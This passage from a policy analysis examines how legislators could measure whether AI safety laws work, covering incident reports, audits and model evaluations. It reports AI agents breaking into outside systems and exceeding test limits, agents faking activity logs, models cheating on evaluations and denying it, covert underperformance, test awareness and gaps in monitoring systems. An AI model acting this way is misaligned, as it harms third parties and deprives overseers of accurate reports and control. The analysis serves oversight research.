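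Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

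In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

"Loss of control" has at least three plausible readings. The narrowest includes only cases where a developer tries to stop a model and can't. A middle reading also includes cases where a model escapes the limits its developer set. The broadest includes any harmful action that the developer didn't authorize and didn't stop in time.

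| Incident | Developer can't stop the model | Model escapes its limits | Model takes unauthorized harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Medicare breach | No sign of it | Depends on the limits OpenAI set | Yes |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | No sign of it | Doubtful, since the internet connection was already open | Yes |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | Unclear | Yes, if the model is large enough to qualify |

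OpenAI's 19 cases, Anthropic's four and the Philadelphia tip add up to 24, assuming the 19 include the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. All 24 might be reportable on the broadest reading, but there could be none on the narrowest. At least two would be reportable on the middle reading, because OpenAI also paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

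An OpenAI witness at the California hearing declined to classify the Hugging Face breach while the company was still investigating. The witness said it would matter whether the model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain its actions. The first factor could exclude many incidents in which a model pursues its assigned objective in a harmful way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing theirs, a high score on a test, in a way that OpenAI never intended.

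The bill exempts some tests from its deception category but has no such exemption for loss of control. According to KQED, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did both, then went beyond the assignment by accessing the wider internet. The bill does not specify whether that access would count as loss of control.

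The deception category might cover the Hugging Face breach even if the loss-of-control category did not. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the case in July, nobody had reported whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Officials would still have to decide whether the faked logs showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

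The Philadelphia tip might not count under any reading of the bill, because the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The model involved belongs to Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, and the company has not published how much computing power it used for training.

Even with a clear definition of an incident, officials could reach different totals. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which an official could record as one incident or several. Anthropic's four break-ins could likewise be recorded as four incidents or as one configuration mistake.

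The June draft would have avoided some of these arguments because it also made any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures reportable. Most of the 24 cases would probably have qualified. But officials have to read every report, and under a broad definition they could miss an important one among hundreds of trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena still favor a broad definition where the reports are short, with narrower categories for more demanding disclosures.

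### When more reports mean fewer incidents

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that developers detect and report. If there are 100 incidents in the first year of a rule and developers report 20 percent of them, officials receive 20 reports. If there are only 60 incidents two years later but developers report half of them, officials receive 30 reports, an increase of 50 percent even though incidents have fallen by 40 percent.

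| | Incidents | Share that developers detect and report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Third year | 60 | 50% | 30 |

A rule that works well could easily produce this pattern. Audits push companies to monitor their models more closely and so detect more incidents, and penalties for hiding incidents push them to report more of those they detect. In the example, developers might have gone from detecting 40 percent of incidents and reporting 50 percent of those to detecting 62.5 percent and reporting 80 percent. An opponent of renewal could point to the 30 reports as proof that the rule had failed. It would be just as easy to mistake a fall in reports for success. If incidents rose from 100 to 150 while the share of incidents reported fell from 40 to 20 percent, reports would drop from 40 to 30.

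Congress could estimate the share of incidents that developers report if it had a second list that didn't come from developers. Suppose victims, journalists and whistleblowers find ten incidents in the first year, and two of those are among the 20 that developers reported. This suggests that developers report about a fifth of all incidents, so the total is around 100. If outsiders find 12 incidents in the third year and developers reported six of them, the share is about half, and the developers' 30 reports that year imply about 60 incidents. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from how many animals they catch twice.

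Outsiders have found some incidents. Hugging Face detected the July breach itself, and Mission Local noted that Reuters had tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The FRONTIER Act's channel for reports from the public could supply more. Congress would get only anonymized totals, so someone with access to the original reports would have to match the incidents outsiders found with those developers reported.

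The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. That is doubtful here, because a break-in at a well-known company will probably make both lists, while a failure inside a test system may make neither. If so, the estimated total will be too low. With only two or six matches, it will also be very rough, though still better than counting reports as incidents.

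Incident counts also depend on how much AI is used. If companies run three times as many agents and incidents rise by half, the public is exposed to more incidents even though the rate per agent has fallen by half. To calculate that rate, Congress would need to know how much developers used their models, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't require incident reports to include.

### Measures that hold up better

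Severe incidents, such as a hospital shutdown or a large theft, are hard to hide, so their number depends less than some other measures on how thoroughly companies report. But severe incidents are rare, so Congress can learn little from their number over a few years, and severity depends partly on luck. The Philadelphia tip did little damage because it went to spam, but a more convincing one might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

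How quickly a developer notices an incident indicates how well it monitors its models. OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, according to Mission Local, but the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead. Hugging Face then detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. It would help to know how often developers discover their own incidents and how often the victims discover them first.

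Average detection times can mislead, however. A company that starts searching its old logs will find incidents from months earlier, and its average will get worse because it is being more careful. Recent months also look better than they were, because incidents that take a long time to detect haven't been found yet. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. Its agents may have behaved better afterward, or later cases may not have been found by October. A fairer measure is the share of incidents from a given period that the developer found within, say, 30 days.

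The time from discovery to report shows whether a company complies with its deadline. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly can report late without breaking the rule. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach three months after it happened. That delay could have come from slow detection, investigation or notification, and a reviewer would respond differently to each.

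The required reports would not show these delays separately. Under SB 53, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute text on CounselStack. The FRONTIER Act's list is similar. Neither list includes the date of discovery, which would make both delays measurable, although the Commerce Department could add it by regulation.

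Repeated causes are often more informative than the total number of incidents. A company that has four incidents because of one mistake and then fixes it is doing better than one that has two incidents with the same cause a year apart. Snow told the California hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach and hadn't managed to fix it in time. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to disclose whether they had seen similar events before. Companies have some room to describe a repeated failure as a new one, so someone outside the company needs to check the causes.

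Near misses, in which something goes wrong but does no harm, are more common than accidents and can expose the same weaknesses. SB 53 doesn't cover most of them because most of its categories of reportable incident require injury. Near misses are the easiest incidents to keep quiet, so an increase in reports may only show that companies trust the reporting system more. A reviewer should use the reports to find out what is going wrong, but will need other evidence to judge how often it happens.

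### How aviation handles reports and investigations

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns against using the number of reports on a problem to estimate how common it is.

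Serious accidents go to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the aviation regulator and publishes what it believes caused each accident. Pilots can be candid with NASA because it doesn't punish them, but the Board can subpoena records and witnesses when people are unwilling to cooperate.

The House bills would create only the reporting half of this system. Neither gives the Commerce Department the power to subpoena a developer's records or question its staff after an incident. The FRONTIER Act does let the Attorney General sue a developer that violates its reporting duties, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. But a company can have a serious incident without breaking any rule and report it on time, and the Attorney General would then have no grounds to sue.

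An outside investigation of an incident can depend heavily on the company's consent. METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI allowed it. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. A legislature deciding whether to renew safety rules would most want to know those two things. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, but a prosecutor mainly looks for violations of existing law.

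Arnold and Llerena want governments to have investigative powers because officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious incident. They would also let a company file a brief notice at first and a fuller report once it has dealt with the emergency. Two-stage reporting would suit a renewal review well, since companies rarely know enough within 72 hours to establish a cause.

The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate digital failures. The board had no subpoena power, but it produced a detailed account of a breach of Microsoft's email systems. No statute required the board to exist, and the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was still investigating a major breach of US telecommunications companies.

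## Audit findings

An auditor can examine a developer's safeguards before anything goes wrong, whereas a company's incident report describes a single failure that the company noticed. But passing an audit can mean either that the company followed its own safety framework or that the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Legislators need to know which the auditor checked.

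### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a company's framework requires it to give each new model 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and to delay the release if the model gets more than 45 right. An auditor could confirm from the logs that the company ran every test and respected the cutoff. The company would pass the audit even if the questions did not reliably show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

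Compliance audits can also favor companies that promise little. A company that commits to testing its models every week will probably miss a week sometimes, and its auditor will record a deviation, while a company that commits to "appropriate testing" will rarely deviate. Companies can also reduce their deviations by rewriting their frameworks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could replace weekly tests with monthly ones if it published a justification within 30 days and still met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. A fall in deviations is good news only if the framework is still as demanding, so a reviewer has to read each audit alongside the framework that applied at the time.

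The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would combine the two jobs in one review, but the FRONTIER Act separates them.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large developers, including very large ones | Very large developers only |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the company followed its published framework | Whether the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
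| Who does the work | A competent third party, with no license required | An organization that the Commerce Department licenses |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| When the duty begins | A year after enactment | A year after the Department licenses an organization able to take the work |

The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out what each report must contain. A compliance auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied" with its framework and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. An adequacy assessor must describe the evidence and any limits on access to it, identify each deficiency or material weakness, and recommend corrections.

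The company then has 14 days to tell the adequacy assessor how it will respond, and the assessor has a week to give a signed opinion on whether the response is good enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Commerce Department a summary of the findings. That summary must include the assessor's view of whether the company conformed to its framework, so two auditors may judge the same company's compliance. If they disagreed, legislators would have some evidence of how much the word "substantially" is open to interpretation.

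Two competent assessors could agree on every fact about a model's safeguards and still disagree about whether they are adequate, because one expects the model to do more good. The specific weaknesses assessors identify are therefore more useful to Congress than their overall verdicts.

Under the bill, compliance auditors must follow generally accepted auditing approaches, but frontier AI has few of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if a company tried to deceive its auditor. These levels would help legislators compare audits by how much the auditor could verify. A clean result from an auditor who read only the company's own documents deserves less confidence than the same result from one who searched the company's logs.

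### What outside reviewers found in 2026

Developers have already voluntarily let outsiders review some of their work. Most of the published reviews come from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Updates* page lists eight reviews of individual companies between March and early November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in a broader pilot, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

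The review most relevant to a renewal vote is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

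A finding of low risk goes out of date quickly. If risk is low because models can't yet do much harm, it could rise with the next model even if the company's safeguards stay the same. How well the safeguards would work on a more capable model matters more for renewal, and the October review is discouraging on that point. The review doesn't show that the risk was high, though, since a company can reach the right conclusion with a weak argument.

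METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI models might dangerously speed up research and development, followed a similar pattern. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. Anthropic published a new risk report in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed its early warning threshold.

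That November finding shows why Congress should assess compliance and risk separately. A compliance auditor should determine whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's policy, but a model can cross one while the danger is still small. METR has mostly worked on questions other than compliance. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and explained that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Legislators would be misusing that evaluation if they cited it as proof that Anthropic kept its promises.

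In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. Reuters reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) that OpenAI later said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated this claim. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

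An auditor's finding is evidence of a weakness, but someone has to test the fix to show that the audit made anyone safer. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment for this purpose, and legislators should ask how often the Department used that power.

Outside reviews can also help in ways that don't appear in an auditor's findings. Anthropic found one of its four break-ins in August because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

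Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also noted that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Because developers agreed to these reviews without a federal mandate, Congress could not assume that a later law caused every audit conducted under it. A legal duty would matter most at companies that have given few outsiders access, and at any company that wanted to end a review because it disliked the results.

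### When companies choose their own auditors

Under both House proposals, each developer would choose its auditor. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer pay its compliance auditor, although the payment couldn't depend on the results and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. An auditor that wants to work for the developer again would still have a reason to be lenient.

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat already required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested another arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned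 about half of 473 plants to the new system, while the rest kept choosing their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

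Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

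Average pollution also fell modestly at plants in the new system, by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants. Most of the drop came from the plants that had been polluting most, which were also the most likely to face penalties if the regulator learned their true pollution levels. The trial tested several changes together, so it doesn't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fee and the repeat measurements.

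### Auditing about five companies

Perhaps five companies would be large enough to need an adequacy assessment under the FRONTIER Act. With so few clients, the pressure on auditors could be worse than in Gujarat. An auditor with two clients that paid the same amount would lose half its income from this work if one left.

Random assignment would also be harder, because an auditor that moved from one developer to another would know the trade secrets of both, and few organizations have the expertise to do the work. It would be more practical for the Commerce Department to assign each developer an auditor with no conflict of interest for a fixed term of, say, three years. Congress could pay for this through a central fund, since the bill already lets the Department charge large developers a registration fee.

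Repeat checks carry over better to AI audits, as long as they concern facts. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a probe in a smokestack and compare the reading with the auditor's. No instrument can measure whether a framework is adequate, but a second team can check whether a company ran the tests it described, or what share of its AI agents it monitored. Suppose an auditor confirmed 100 such facts and was wrong about five. A second team that rechecked 20 at random would have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the auditor was wrong about ten, the chance would be about 90 percent. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings but doesn't require such assessments on any schedule. Random checks would deter careless or dishonest auditors more than checks made only after something has gone wrong.

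The bill also requires the Department to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives auditors a reason to be strict, but it could also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. A long list of findings might then reflect the auditor's fear of losing its license as much as the state of the developer's safeguards.

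The pollution results depended on a regulator that could punish plants once it knew their true pollution levels. The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point. It penalizes very large developers for conduct such as denying an auditor access or misrepresenting findings, but not for having an inadequate framework. The Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections mandatory, and an auditor who finds an imminent risk must refer it to the Secretary for a possible emergency order. Otherwise, a developer might be able to receive a bad report and change very little. A review before a renewal vote should therefore check whether accurate audits are failing to reduce risk.

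An auditor may lack independence even if the company it audits doesn't pay it. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

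METR's harsh review the following month suggests that such ties don't prevent criticism, although outsiders can't tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. A statute would answer part of the objection by stopping developers from withdrawing an auditor's access at will. The FRONTIER Act's explicit ban for compliance auditors covers only financial interests. For licensed assessors, the Commerce Department would write broader conflict-of-interest rules, which could cover friendships, shared offices and recent employment. If those rules were too strict, they might exclude everyone with the skills to do the work.

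The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the supply and independence of licensed auditors and on what keeps new auditors from entering the market, and would recommend ways to protect auditors' independence. The first report, due within a year of enactment, might have little to cover, because the Department has 180 days just to write the licensing rules. The reports would also leave out the unlicensed third parties that do compliance audits. The bill doesn't require the Office to check whether anyone's findings are correct, so Congress could learn that there were enough independent auditors but not whether their audits were accurate.

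### What legislators would see

Under the FRONTIER Act, each full adequacy report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the findings first. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, but the audit provisions don't require anyone to send them to Congress.

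Adequacy reports are exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, as the audit reports in the June draft would be. The exemption doesn't mention the compliance audits, which are in a separate section of the bill, but a company could invoke the Act's general protection for trade secrets. But the Act doesn't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, so a committee could ask for the full reports and subpoena them if necessary. Members outside that committee might have to vote based on the public versions.

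The public versions could leave out a lot. The bill allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and also a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms." An adequacy report is largely about those mechanisms, so a company that read the phrase broadly could black out most of it. A redaction in an adequacy report must be reasonably necessary, the public version must explain it, and the Commerce Department must review it within 30 days if the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general objects. The section on compliance audits also requires an explanation but has no such process for disputes.

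Redactions have already limited what readers can learn from voluntary reviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can't check whether the hidden evidence supports those conclusions. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed.

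Secrecy can also make a company look safer. In the October review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Legislators who read only the public version would have formed too favorable a view. Anthropic did not redact METR's review, although it had the right to veto publication. At OpenAI, the reviewers wrote a 61-page report for the company and published a shorter account.

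Some secrecy is justified because a detailed description of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker, and auditors are targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What developers could publish safely

Much of the information Congress needs would give attackers and competitors very little help. Each developer could publish how many weaknesses its auditor found at each level of severity, and how many of those it corrected within six months. The breakdown matters for corrections too, because a company that fixed 18 of 20 weaknesses could report a 90 percent correction rate even if the remaining two were the only severe ones. The auditor should decide both how severe a weakness is and whether the company has fixed it. If reporting an unfixed severe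 weakness might attract attackers, the company could delay publishing that figure for a few months.

These counts would be most useful for tracking one company over time with the same auditor. Comparisons between companies would be less reliable, because a strict auditor will find more weaknesses than a lenient one at an equally safe company. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by defining the severity levels itself and having a second auditor grade a sample of findings without seeing the original grades.

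Developers could also disclose how often they refused or delayed an auditor's request for access, and what kind of information the auditor wanted. The bill already requires assessors to describe material limits on their access, but a company might redact the description. With a count, readers would at least be aware of possible gaps like those in the Hugging Face investigation.

Auditors should also state in every public audit whether any of their conclusions depend on redacted evidence, as METR already does in its reviews. Congress could then have the Government Accountability Office read the full reports in a secure setting and tell members whether the evidence supports those conclusions. Under the current bill, the Office would study only the market for auditors, so this would require an amendment.

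## Model evaluation results

A company can pass every audit while its models become more dangerous, so legislators also need tests of the models. These tests, called evaluations, measure a model's dangerous capabilities, its tendency to misbehave, or the strength of its safeguards against misuse.

### Capability, behavior and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a simulated company network. For these tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off the filters that developers build into their public products, because it wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of the model. A law that requires safety frameworks and incident reports isn't meant to make models worse at hacking, so high scores don't mean that the law has failed, even if they double every few months.

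Capability tests help show how much a rule could achieve. Safeguards on American models prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so safeguards on the best closed models may now delay attackers for less time than they used to.

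Behavior tests put a model in a situation where it could break a rule and record how often it does. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer it was running on. The Decoder reported rates from 7.8 percent of test runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, and AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models. A developer can change its training, so behavior results could reflect a rule's influence in a way that capability results can't. Behavior results can also get worse, as in September, when AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models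 had.

Safeguard tests measure whether testers can get harmful help from the version of a model that the public uses. They are the most direct evidence of whether a rule reduces risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A capability test run with the safeguards off would give both products the same score, although they pose very different risks to the public.

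Better safeguards don't prove that a law caused them. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, AISI concluded in December 2025 that safeguards were already improving, though testers could still get around them in every system and protection varied between companies. There was no federal rule at the time. If safeguards kept improving at the same pace after a law took effect, Congress would have little reason to credit the law.

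None of these tests shows what the rules cost or what would replace them.

### How much can change in three years

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

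Some of this increase came from changes in the testing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported an intermediate score of 15.8 percent, describes giving newer models better software tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent to criticize the work. The index also measures commercial usefulness, not danger. Even the best models still fall short in some ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Still, a three-year law passed in October 2025 would have been barely a third of the way through its term when the best score reached 41.3 percent.

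Hacking ability is closer to what the House proposals are about. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and three months later it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. If the first rate held for three years, models could complete tasks about 23 times as long, compared with about 200 times at the second rate. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

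These figures come from self-contained exercises that cover only part of a real attack. AISI also tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. An updated version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network has no defenders, and the attacker starts inside it.

The evidence on biological weapons depends more on judgment. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found rapid improvement in every field it tested, including biology. Most public assessments since then come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help make known weapons but did not reach the company's threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought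 Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion in September, again with some uncertainty. The threshold for novel weapons is the ability to substitute for rare experts. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model in the same category because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. A legislator who saw only the category would conclude that nothing had changed since June. Congress should also ask for the underlying scores, because a model can move most of the way to a threshold without crossing it.

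### Tests that wear out

Scores from 2027 and 2029 may not be comparable even if the tests share a name. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI had no rigorous science of evaluation, and the tests have since become harder to maintain. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

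SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended in February that developers stop reporting it. The top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had serious flaws, such as grading software that rejected correct answers. Those flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been mostly a limit of the test.

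OpenAI also found that the problems had leaked. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the grading software required a setting that the instructions never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes.

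OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but soon withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the new test rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months and that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks rejected good solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so it isn't clear whether 80.3 percent is too high or too low.

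Automated graders can also become less accurate as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human judges on older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer ones. For example, it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But if a government agency switched from human to automated grading during a law's term, the switch alone could make capability appear to double or triple.

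### One model, several scores

A model usually does better on hard tasks if it can work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the task length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, although the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours.

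The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so AISI found a trend about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. Two competent agencies using different budgets could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and give Congress very different accounts of the last three years. The budget matters less for some subjects. On a set of health questions, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. METR (2026) suggests reporting a plain score when extra spending barely changes the result, and accounting for spending otherwise.

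Developers and testing firms don't use a common token budget. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that the model, at its highest effort setting, wrote 275 million tokens during the firm's tests, nearly four times as many as the median model. Testers also improve the software that lets models use tools. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch significantly upgraded this software in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

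Safeguards can also distort capability scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on a difficult academic exam. The model ranked at or near the top on tests where an older model answered the questions it refused, but significantly lower where testers counted refusals as failures.

### Models that recognize a test

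Behavior tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as it does in real use. Anthropic has checked this by reading signs of a model's internal state while it works. LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a real choice, in 43 percent of the transcripts from one audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behavior.

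Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of situations it recognizes as tests and 10 percent of those it does not. If it recognizes 32 percent of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 7.4 percent. If the next model misbehaves at the same two rates but recognizes 43 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 6.6 percent. Congress might credit the law for this drop even though the model's underlying behavior had not improved.

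The error can also go the other way, since a model that believes nothing is at stake may be more reckless, as in Anthropic's four break-ins, where the company had told the models they were in a simulation. After incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low," which suggests its earlier tests had made it too confident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible undetected test awareness among its limitations.

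Models may also covertly perform below their ability, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). A model that cheats by finding the answer online looks more capable than it is. When AISI questioned models afterward, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI has people read the transcripts before it publishes capability results, but this is slow, and AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect.

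### A series Congress could use

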